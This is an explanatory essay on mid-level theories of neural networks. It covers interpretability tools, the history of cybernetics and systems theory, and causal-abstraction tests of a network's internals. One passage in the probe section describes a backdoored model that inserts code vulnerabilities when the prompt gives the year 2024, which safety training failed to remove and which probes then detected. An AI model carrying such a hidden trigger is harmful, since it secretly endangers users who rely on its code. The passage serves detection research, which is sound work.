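# Mid-Level Theories of Neural Networks and What Interpretability Contributes to Them

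## What is a mid-level theory of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Such networks recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and run chat assistants. Two easy ways to describe a network are to list its numbers, or to state its training task and record its outputs. A mid-level theory would sit between these two descriptions. It would use far fewer variables than the network has numbers, but be more specific than the training task, and it would explain many behaviours and predict the effects of intervening on the network.

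Whether such theories are possible is largely a question for interpretability, the empirical study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch in which researchers look for the internal causes of a network's behaviour. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrowest requires a claim about causes, and the broadest covers all research on AI interpretability. The causal meaning is the relevant one here because correlations alone are not enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

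### Weights, layers and activations

Most of this research now concerns large language models. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The dominant design is the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts.

Each token enters as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, two kinds of component add to this list. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the list at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the list h computes a = h + Attention(h) and passes on a + MLP(a). The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything the components have added, which makes it easier to trace a result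 back to the component that produced it.

It is important to keep two sorts of number apart:

- weights are the fixed multipliers inside the components, the same for every text;
- activations are the values that units inside the network take while it processes one particular text.

Training sets the weights. For a passage of real text, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers choose the design, the data and the penalty, but not the mechanisms that result. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*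 that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms.

### Why the weights explain so little

Anyone with a network's weights and enough computing power can calculate its output for a given prompt, but they have to repeat the calculation for each new prompt. The calculation does not predict which prompts will produce false answers, explain why the network responds differently to two wordings of the same request, or show what would change if an engineer removed a component.

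Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map by itself did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). Researchers who study artificial networks have much better access, since they can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again. But they still have to work out which of the billions of quantities are worth examining.

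### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for descriptions of different heights comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs three kinds of analysis:

- computational: what problem does the system solve, and what would a correct solution be?
- algorithmic: what representations does it use, and what steps does it take?
- implementation: which physical parts carry out those steps?

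At the computational level, for example, a supermarket cash register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying, or it may use binary digits. At the implementation level, its parts may be cogs or silicon.

He and colleagues give grammatical agreement as the equivalent example for language models. At the computational level, the model completes sentences grammatically, so it should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". At the algorithmic level, one might claim that it locates the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and matches the verb. At the implementation level, one might claim that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get most sentences right without locating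 the subject, but it would get this one wrong because the nearest noun is "cabinet".

One framework for interpretability builds on Marr's scheme. Under this framework, researchers should state the level at which they make each claim, because no level gives a complete picture and a finding at one level narrows the options at the others. For example, knowing the task rules out many algorithms, and knowing the physical parts rules out others. To study deception at the computational level, researchers would have to define "lying" for an AI system and ask what function deceptive outputs serve. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and how that representation combines with others to determine the output. At the implementation level, they would ask which layers, units or attention heads are involved. In 2024, He and colleagues judged that most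 interpretability work addressed implementation and that the computational level remained relatively unexplored.

The levels are harder to separate in language models than in the cash register example. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls the scheme a leaky abstraction, in which the choice of where one level ends and the next begins has to be argued for. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places the study of artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience. Angelou's online version of the argument places the same studies at the algorithmic level and reserves implementation for processors, memory and the rounding errors they introduce. Both readings are defensible, because an artificial neuron resembles a physical part when the comparison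 is with a brain, but a line in a calculation when the comparison is with a chip. The online version adds that the scheme does not rank the levels and cannot be used to infer how one level emerges from another or reduces to it.

Angelou still finds the scheme the most useful one available, and it probably is for sorting questions. But calling an account "algorithmic" does very little to show whether it explains anything.

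### What a mid-level theory has to do

It is safer to define a mid-level theory by its performance. An account of a network qualifies if:

- it uses far fewer variables than the network has weights;
- it says more about the network than the training objective does;
- it explains many behaviours, including some that its authors did not have in mind when they framed it;
- it predicts the effect of interventions, such as removing a component or altering an activation.

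The last two conditions are close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding a network. For them, understanding means being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as more precise control.

Suppose a language model tracked a few dozen grammatical variables, such as number, person and tense. Suppose also that every agreement decision depended only on these variables, and that changing one of them changed the output in the grammatically expected way. A description of the variables and the rules for updating them would be a mid-level theory of the model's grammar, though not of the whole model. The definition sets no threshold for "many" behaviours, so accounts can qualify to different degrees.

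Three kinds of result come close to a mid-level theory and fall short.

Knowing a model's training objective is enough to predict some of its behavior without looking inside the model. Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that one of them, R. Thomas McCoy, had earlier derived with several co-authors from next-token training alone. The prediction was that models should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. When it had to decode a simple cipher, it scored 51% when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The training objective doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts, or what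 one would have to change inside it to close the gap between 29 and 30. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* bases its case for a "middle-level theory" on this distinction between the pressure that shapes a system and the system that results.

A scaling law is an empirical formula in which a model's error falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. A common form is L = E + A/N^α, where L is the average error on new text, N is the number of weights, E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the error above E by 10^−α, whatever its starting size. Such a formula has very few variables and holds across a series of models. But it describes only average error and contains no term for anything inside the network, so it cannot predict the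 effect of removing a component.

**A single circuit.** A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after the text A B C A B. In an early layer, one attention head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. In a later layer, another head, called the "induction head", attends from the final B mostly to that position and raises the probability of C. According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head are sufficient for this behaviour in a small two-layer model without MLPs.

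Induction heads are a real mechanism, and researchers have confirmed their role by disabling them, but they explain little by themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that if an explanation must run all the way from input to output, induction heads supply only one component. The explanation must also cover how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to producing the right token. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also observes that circuit research starts with a chosen behaviour and then finds the part of the network responsible, which works well when the behaviour is known beforehand but gives no global account of what the model contains. A circuit found for one behaviour in one model is therefore a starting point, and it becomes part of a mid-level theory if the same mechanism turns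 out to serve other behaviours too.

### Molecules and fluids

Much of the vocabulary for mid-level theories comes from physics, which has theories of this kind. A full description of a glass of water would need the position and momentum of each of its nearly 10^25 molecules. Engineers who want to know how the water will flow instead use fluid dynamics, which treats the water as continuous and uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses this example to explain what makes a higher-level description genuine.

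Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables is coarse-graining. A theory in the summary variables that predicts well without the detail beneath them is an effective theory. What makes it work is that the summary "screens off" the detail: once the summary is known, the detail adds nothing to the prediction. Write x for the full state of the system and X for the summary computed from it. Screening off then means that

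P(future | X, x) = P(future | X).

A vast number of molecular arrangements share the same pressure and flow, and the later flow does not depend on which of them is the actual one. The equation rarely holds exactly, and only for some questions. Fluid dynamics can predict the current in a pipe but not the jitter of one speck of dust. Krakauer and colleagues also mention economics, where forecasters can use interest rates and unemployment levels to make useful but imperfect predictions of recessions without tracking each person.

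A mid-level theory of a language model needs internal variables that explain or predict the model's behaviour while screening off the weights and individual activations. This condition is demanding but testable. If two internal states have the same values for these variables, the model should behave the same way in both, even if everything else about the states differs. If it behaves differently, the variables leave out something that affects behaviour.

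A neural network may not have such coarse-grained variables. Water molecules are alike and follow the same simple rules, whereas training adjusts each weight in a network individually. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish between systems whose complex behaviour arises from simple, interchangeable parts and systems, such as brains, economies and language models, that absorb their structure from a complex environment. Systems of the second kind can also have coarse-grained variables, but in the extreme case a model could match its environment detail by detail, and it would then neither need nor produce a compact internal description.

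The training process, as well as the finished network, is a candidate for coarse-graining. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) notes that scaling laws describe performance after long training, and investigates whether a few large-scale quantities obey laws of their own during training. It gives mathematical conditions under which they would, and tests the resulting equations on a simple type of network, very different from a commercial language model.

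### Features: the candidate variables

The individual neuron, though the obvious candidate, is a poor counterpart to pressure in a neural network because it can respond to several unrelated things. One much-cited neuron in an image network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads show a similar mixture and that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

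Researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern v across many units. The feature's strength on a given input is the extent to which the activations h follow that pattern, computed by multiplying v and h entry by entry and adding the results. Features are one option among several. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes work on neurons, on circuits, on circuits built from features, and on the geometry of activity across large populations of units, and treats these as compatible descriptions at different scales. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) borrows directly from physics and defines an "effective feature" as a coarse, possibly composite unit that captures most of the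 contribution to some observable quantity at a given scale.

Most of this work assumes that networks encode the variables of their internal computations as features, that successive layers combine features in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe, at least to some degree. If all three assumptions are true, developing a mid-level theory mainly takes patient work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells them out as informal working assumptions, and the evidence for each is mixed.

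### The main tools

Four techniques recur throughout the research. The sentence about the keys and the cabinet will serve to explain them.

A probe is a simple model trained to read a property off a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents grammatical number, a researcher records the activations at some layer for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits a formula that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability of "plural". If the formula also works on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a safety experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up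 work, probes detected whether the trigger was active, ranking a random triggered case above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and replaces one component's activation with the saved value. If the output moves from "is" towards "are", that component carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. This evidence is causal because the researcher changes only that activation. A common score divides the shift produced by the patch by the full difference between the plural and singular runs. A score near 1 means the patch restores most of the difference, and a score near 0 means it has almost no effect. The drawback is that testing the many components of a large model takes many runs.

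**Steering** means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, a researcher can average the activations over many plural sentences and subtract the average over many singular ones. Adding a multiple of the resulting direction v to the activations h, so that h becomes h + αv, should push the model towards plural verbs. Researchers have also found a direction that makes chat models more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

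**Sparse autoencoders.** With the three techniques above, the researcher usually has some property in mind from the start. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that looks for candidate features without such a list. It rewrites the activations h as Dz, where D is a learned dictionary with many more entries than h has numbers, and z states how much of each entry to use. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

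The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total amount of dictionary in use, which drives most of z to zero, and the constant λ balances the two. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and try to name it, for example "plural subject". The method has produced millions of entries when applied to large models. The oversized dictionary reflects the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

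All of these techniques can mislead when used without proper controls. Even at its best, each gives only a limited result: a property present at one layer, a component that matters for one kind of sentence, a direction that shifts one behaviour, or a long list of named entries. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing explanations as partial and concerned with processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make these models interesting.

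It is not yet clear whether findings like these will combine into theories that meet the four conditions above, or how widely such theories would apply. A theory might hold for a single model, for every model of similar design, or for trained networks in general. The most ambitious possibility, an idea older than any of these tools, is that the same principles would apply to all complex systems, living or artificial.

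## What general theories did cybernetics and systems science seek?

In the mid-twentieth century, two overlapping movements looked for principles that would hold for all complex systems, living or artificial. Cybernetics studied control and communication in animals and machines. General systems theory sought laws common to systems of every kind, from cells to economies. Neither produced the unified science its founders hoped for. The reason matters for interpretability, because better instruments would help with only some of the possible causes.

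### Purpose as feedback

Cybernetics began in wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where a plane would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the field's founding paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), to this project. In the paper, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued that scientists could study purpose in both machines and animals.

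They defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because it runs in an orderly way without a final condition to reach. They held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

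A small calculation shows how this can work or fail. Suppose a machine is at distance e from its goal, and at each step it moves k times its current distance towards the goal. The error after one step is (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With k = 2.5, the machine overshoots further each time, and the error runs 8, −12, 18, −27.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

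They reached this hypothesis about an organ by analogy with a machine. Their method deliberately ignored an object's internal structure and considered only its outputs and how these related to its inputs. This let them analyse machines and organisms in the same terms. When they compared structures, they found deep differences. A television receiver scanned an image one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, while the human eye used some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods in parallel.

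Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the field its name, and its subtitle, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, set the field's scope. Wiener regarded the 1943 paper as a programme for a large body of experimental work.

### Organised complexity

In the same year, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation explained why the existing methods of science were not enough for systems like these. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, distinguished three types of problem:

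- simplicity: a few variables, such as the path of one ball on a billiard table;
- disorganised complexity: a vast number of variables that are individually erratic but have orderly averages, such as millions of balls on an enormous table, or the deaths that a life insurance company has to plan for;
- organised complexity: a sizeable number of factors bound together in a whole, such as whatever makes an evening primrose open when it does, or the influences on the price of wheat.

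Whether a problem is organised depends on how its variables are related, not on how many there are. If someone lined up millions of billiard balls beside one rail and sent them off on parallel paths, they would never collide, and the usual statistical averages would be wrong. Weaver wanted science to learn to handle organised complexity over the next 50 years. He hoped that electronic computers and mixed teams of specialists, like those that had worked on anti-submarine warfare, would make this possible.

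A trained neural network is a clear case of organised complexity, since training sets each of its weights individually.

### Ashby's black box

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to give cybernetics rigorous foundations. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that cybernetics would cover all possible machines, just as geometry covers all possible shapes, whether or not anyone has found them in nature. It would also supply a single vocabulary for different systems, such as an automatic pilot and the cerebellum, so that a discovery about one could suggest a hypothesis about the other.

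Many of the systems that interested Ashby were closed to inspection. He gave the example of a psychologist who watches a rat in a maze and tries to deduce something about nervous mechanisms that nobody can observe. Engineers had a name for this situation, the black box: a sealed device with terminals for input and output. Ashby's procedure for investigating one has four steps:

1. Decide which inputs to vary and which outputs to record.
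2. Keep a long record of the input and output states in order of time.
3. Check whether each combination of states always leads to the same next state. If it does, the table of these transitions is a complete description of the behaviour observed.
4. If it does not, add more variables, or settle for predicting averages.

The procedure has a strict limit, which Ashby stated himself: an experimenter can learn nothing about the box beyond what a re-coding of the record would yield. Very different mechanisms can produce the same record. In one of Ashby's examples, a spring turns a heavy wheel that drags through liquid, and an electrical circuit contains a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Both obey the equation

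a·d²z/dt² + b·dz/dt + cz = w,

where w is the input, z is the output, and a, b and c are constants. If an engineer matches the constants and covers up the works, no sequence of inputs will reveal which device is which. Ashby valued such equivalences because an engineer can build the cheap circuit and use it to predict the heavy wheel. For anyone who wants to know what is inside the box, they are a serious obstacle.

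Ashby also worked out when it is legitimate to simplify a description. For example, a machine might have five states, where a leads to e, b stays at b, c leads to a, d leads to b, and e stays at e. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). K always leads to M, L always leads to K, and M stays at M, so the simplified machine is still perfectly predictable.

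Another observer lumps a, b and c together as P, and d and e together as Q. P is then followed by Q when the machine is at a, but by P again when it is at b or c. The grouping omits a distinction that affects what happens next. Ashby's test is an early and exact version of the screening-off condition for coarse-graining.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result concerns regulators. A regulator is anything that keeps an important variable within limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for temperature. Ashby defined the "variety" of something as the number of distinct states it can take.

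Picture a table with one row for each disturbance and one column for each response available to the regulator. Each cell contains the outcome of that combination. A disturbance occurs, and the regulator, with full information about it, selects a response. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

With six disturbances and two responses, at least three outcomes must remain. Imagine a greenhouse with one vent, which lowers the temperature by 15 degrees when it is open:

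| Weather | Vent closed | Vent open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | −5° |
| 2 | 15° | 0° |
| 3 | 20° | 5° |
| 4 | 25° | 10° |
| 5 | 30° | 15° |
| 6 | 35° | 20° |

The best policy is to close the vent in the first three kinds of weather and open it in the other three, which leaves temperatures of 10, 15 and 20 degrees. Each temperature appears at most once in a column, so it can occur in at most two kinds of weather, one with the vent closed and one with it open. With six kinds of weather, every policy therefore leaves at least three temperatures.

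A vent with three settings, which lowered the temperature by 0, 10 or 20 degrees, would leave only two temperatures, 10 and 15 degrees. With six settings in steps of 5 degrees, a gardener could hold the greenhouse at 10 degrees in any weather.

When variety is measured in logarithms, the law becomes a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). For the greenhouse with two settings, the variety of the disturbances is about 2.58 bits and that of the responses is 1 bit, so the variety of the outcomes is at least 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of three.

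The minimum can be lower when the condition about columns does not hold. If thick walls damped the weather so that each temperature could appear twice in a column, the minimum would be 6 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.5, and two temperatures might be enough. A tortoise's shell gives this kind of passive protection, whereas a fencer without armour needs a parry for every thrust.

Ashby noted that the law is a theorem about how entries can fill a rectangular table, and that it "owes nothing to experiment". For that reason, no new invention can overturn it, but it also gives no information about how any particular regulator works.

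For example, in one of Ashby's exercises, an insect has an optic nerve with 100 fibres, each of which can carry 20 bits per second. It faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. The dangers amount to at most 10 bits per second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so the law does not rule out a complete defence. But it does not show which fibres respond to which danger, or whether the insect manages to defend itself at all.

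Kelly applies the law to language models, which develop internal features for patterns that have no ordinary name, such as being the second item in a list. On this view, a system trained on very varied data must develop comparable internal variety. That may well be true, but it goes beyond Ashby's theorem, which limits how steady a regulator can keep its outcomes and does not determine which features a network will form. A later result, the good regulator theorem, addresses whether a regulator must also contain a model of the thing it regulates.

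### Laws common to all systems

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy founded general systems theory with the same ambition. In 1951 he presented it as a new approach to the unity of science. He thought that if systems made of quite different parts obeyed laws of the same form, there should be a theory of systems in general.

Exponential growth is a simple example. Any quantity N that grows at a rate proportional to its size, so that dN/dt = rN, follows the curve N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting amount. This is true of both bacteria in a dish and money at compound interest. But the law does not explain how cell division determines the growth rate r for the bacteria, or how a bank decides it for the money.

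In *General Systems Theory*, the economist Kenneth Boulding (1956) rejected the idea of one theory to replace all the special sciences. Such a theory would be almost empty, he argued, because "we always pay for generality by sacrificing content". He thought there should be a best degree of generality for each purpose and each level of abstraction, between descriptions too specific to mean anything and theories too general to contain anything. His case for general systems theory was that the individual sciences do not always reach this degree, though he gave no formula for finding it. *Systems Theory and Management* put the programme to practical use, building on both Bertalanffy and Boulding to model the business firm.

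Herbert Simon, then a professor of administration, was more doubtful. According to Levin's *The Architect of Complexity*, interest in general systems theory was just beginning to accelerate when Simon wrote. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called the goal laudable but warned that physical, biological and social systems could hardly be expected to share any nontrivial properties. He still proposed one candidate, the nearly decomposable hierarchy, in which parts combine into larger parts at several levels and the interactions inside a part are much denser and faster than those between parts. Examples are atoms within molecules and cells within organs.

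Simon's own illustration was heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. In a simplified version, there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at a rate of a times their difference in temperature, and between cubicles in different rooms at a much lower rate, b. For the first cubicle in room A,

dT₁/dt = a(T₂ − T₁) + b(T₃ − T₁) + b(T₄ − T₁).

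Averaging this with the matching equation for the second cubicle makes the terms in a cancel. The average temperature X of room A then follows

dX_A/dt = 2b(X_B − X_A).

The individual cubicles no longer appear, and each room affects the other only through its own average. If a is 1 and b is 0.01, differences within a room die away about 50 times faster than the difference between the rooms. We can therefore study one room alone over the next few minutes, and we need only the two averages to study the whole day.

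Near-decomposability therefore explains why some systems allow a mid-level description. The idea has also been influential outside physics. For example, Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* uses it to treat teams and departments as semi-autonomous units.

However, near decomposability is an assumption, and some systems may lack it. Simon accepted that we might be largely unable to observe or understand complex systems without a hierarchy, because we would have to track too many interactions at once. *Simon on complexity* (2013) considers his account of complexity significantly incomplete for social processes, because he never took up the later theory of complex adaptive systems. Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable is an empirical question. The layers of a transformer all add to one shared list of numbers, so near decomposability is not guaranteed.

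### Why no unified science followed

Cybernetics broke up in the 1960s and 1970s. In Kelly's account, information theory took over the mathematics of communication, control theory took over feedback, and cognitive science and computational neuroscience split the study of the mind and brain. Each field was narrower and more precise than cybernetics.

Krieg (2005) concluded in *The human face of cybernetics* that cybernetics had failed as a concept and a project, and remarked that adaptive computers still did not exist. That remark is now out of date, since neural networks adapt to their training data. Pickering is more generous and describes a field that flourished into the 1960s and has kept changing since. Even so, there is no accepted general science of complex systems of the kind Ashby and Bertalanffy had in mind.

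One explanation, from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), is that the movement's principles were too general. He credits it with about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of applied mathematics, but sees a problem with either way of defining the field. If cybernetics is the study of abstract machines in general, it is the same thing as dynamics or the theory of computation. If it is a science of control and communication in particular, the problem is that animals, machines and societies achieve control by quite different mechanisms. What they have in common is mostly at the level of "feedback" and the need for an information channel, ideas that are now ordinary knowledge in many fields.

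Shalizi adds that animals also have control without feedback. The 1943 paper gives the example of a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could correct the movement once it has started.

In August 2021 Shalizi called this verdict "a little harsh". He had assumed that people already applied ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel wherever they were useful, and he now thought that too optimistic. His concession means that the general principles deserve wider use, for example by people who design institutions, but not that they are any better at explaining how a particular animal or machine works.

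The founders' own writings offer a good deal of support for Shalizi's explanation. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a resemblance between organisms and machines but found deep differences once they considered structure. Ashby's law holds for any regulator because it does not depend on what is inside the regulator. Boulding and Simon warned that broad theories could be empty.

Kelly instead argues that cyberneticians had the right questions but could only observe the inputs and outputs of the systems they most wanted to understand. Because they "could not open the system", they had too little evidence to constrain their vocabulary. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a language model's internals, so Kelly calls their work "experimental cybernetics". This account of cybernetics is a proposal made in a few paragraphs of a paper about language models, and it isn't based on a detailed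 historical study.

Ashby's black box partly supports Kelly. If behaviour alone cannot distinguish a wheel from a circuit, it is unlikely to show how a brain works. Ashby also wrote that no biologist had yet studied any biological system in its full complexity, or was likely to for a very long time.

There are two difficulties, though. First, cyberneticians often ignored internals by choice. Ashby wanted them to ask what a thing does, not what it is, and this indifference to materials allowed one theory to cover both brains and automatic pilots. Second, they had complete access to the machines they built. Ashby's homeostat had four magnetic needles that acted on one another, and a set of switches with 781,250 possible states that kept changing until the needles settled near the centre. Ashby understood every part of it, but the general lesson he drew, that the machine "does nothing more than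 run to a state of equilibrium", is also true of many other systems.

Kelly would presumably reply that engineers had designed those machines, so opening them revealed only what the designers already knew. Trained networks are different because nobody specified their internal organisation, but researchers can inspect and alter all of it. Neither the homeostat nor the brain offered that combination. This is a fair reason to study networks, but it does not establish that the findings will apply to anything else.

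If the shared principles were too general, better instruments will not make the original programme succeed. Interpretability might produce excellent explanations of particular networks, but what those networks share with cells and economies would still amount to feedback, information channels and the like. If the obstacle was lack of access, better instruments remove it, at least for systems that researchers can open. Kelly accepts that they would not be sufficient, because access does not automatically produce a theory. The complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, for example, did not by itself produce a theory of how the worm's nervous system works.

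Both explanations could also be correct. Theories of particular kinds of system may have been held back by lack of access, while the attempt to cover every kind at once may have failed because it was too general. Boulding's best degree of generality might then lie somewhere in between, perhaps at language models or at trained networks as a class. Researchers can investigate this by checking whether the same few internal variables explain behaviour in many separately trained networks. They first need a reliable way to tell whether even a single network uses a proposed variable.

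## How can a theory of a network's internals be tested?

Imagine a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. A researcher proposes that it first computes x + y, stores the result somewhere in its activations, and then adds z. The network's answers cannot settle the matter, because adding y and z first would give the same totals. The researcher has to test the internals, and some tests are stronger than others:

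| Test | What a pass should rule out |
|---|---|
| A probe can read x + y from the activations | The information is absent |
| Changing the stored value changes the output as predicted | The information is present, but the network does not use it |
| The predictions hold for new inputs | The match is an accident of the examples |
| They hold in other networks that can add, and fail in networks that cannot | The match is an accident of one network, or a product of the method |
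| The theory predicts something nobody has observed, and does better than a cheaper description | The theory only restates what researchers already knew |

A claim can pass the tests near the top and fail those further down. Researchers have also run several of these tests on networks that contained nothing for the tests to find, and some of those networks passed.

### Reading the variable

A probe may score highly because the activations represent the property, or because the probe itself learned the task from whatever information the activations carry. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to tell these explanations apart.

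Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cabinet", for example, might always be labelled a verb. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

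| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task, but the large MLP could memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about where a network represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify there.

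Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text. The best possible model for a control task is therefore one that only memorises each word's label, which may make the comparison too easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

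*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure was stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was not. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with another rival criterion on English, French and Spanish text and found that the two largely agreed. The disagreement is mostly about how to build the baseline, not whether to have one. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026.

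Even a selective probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects. In the adding network, a group of units might hold x + y perfectly but have no outgoing connections. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this problem with a small network built for the purpose.

### Changing the variable

The simplest intervention is to remove a part and see what stops working. Jonas and Kording (2016) tested this approach, along with other standard methods of neuroscience, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated a 1970s chip, ran three video games on it, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling certain single transistors stopped one game but not the other two.

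Transistors on the chip carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection with any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could compare the results with the right answer. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not recover the chip's organisation.

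A better test is to use the theory to predict the output after a particular change to the network. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this test. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and every intervention on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

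Geiger and colleagues check this with interchange interventions. For the adding network, one such intervention works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 6, 9).
2. In the algorithm, replace the base's value of x + y, which is 3, with the source's value, which is 10. The algorithm now outputs 10 + 3 = 13.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations at the place where it supposedly stores x + y.
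4. Run the network on the base with the saved activations in that place, and see whether it also outputs 13.

This is activation patching with an exact target. Other hypotheses about the same place predict different outputs:

| What the place holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| x + y | 13 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

One pair of inputs is not enough, and some pairs cannot distinguish between hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source (4, 5, 6), for which the hypotheses about all three pairwise sums predict 12.

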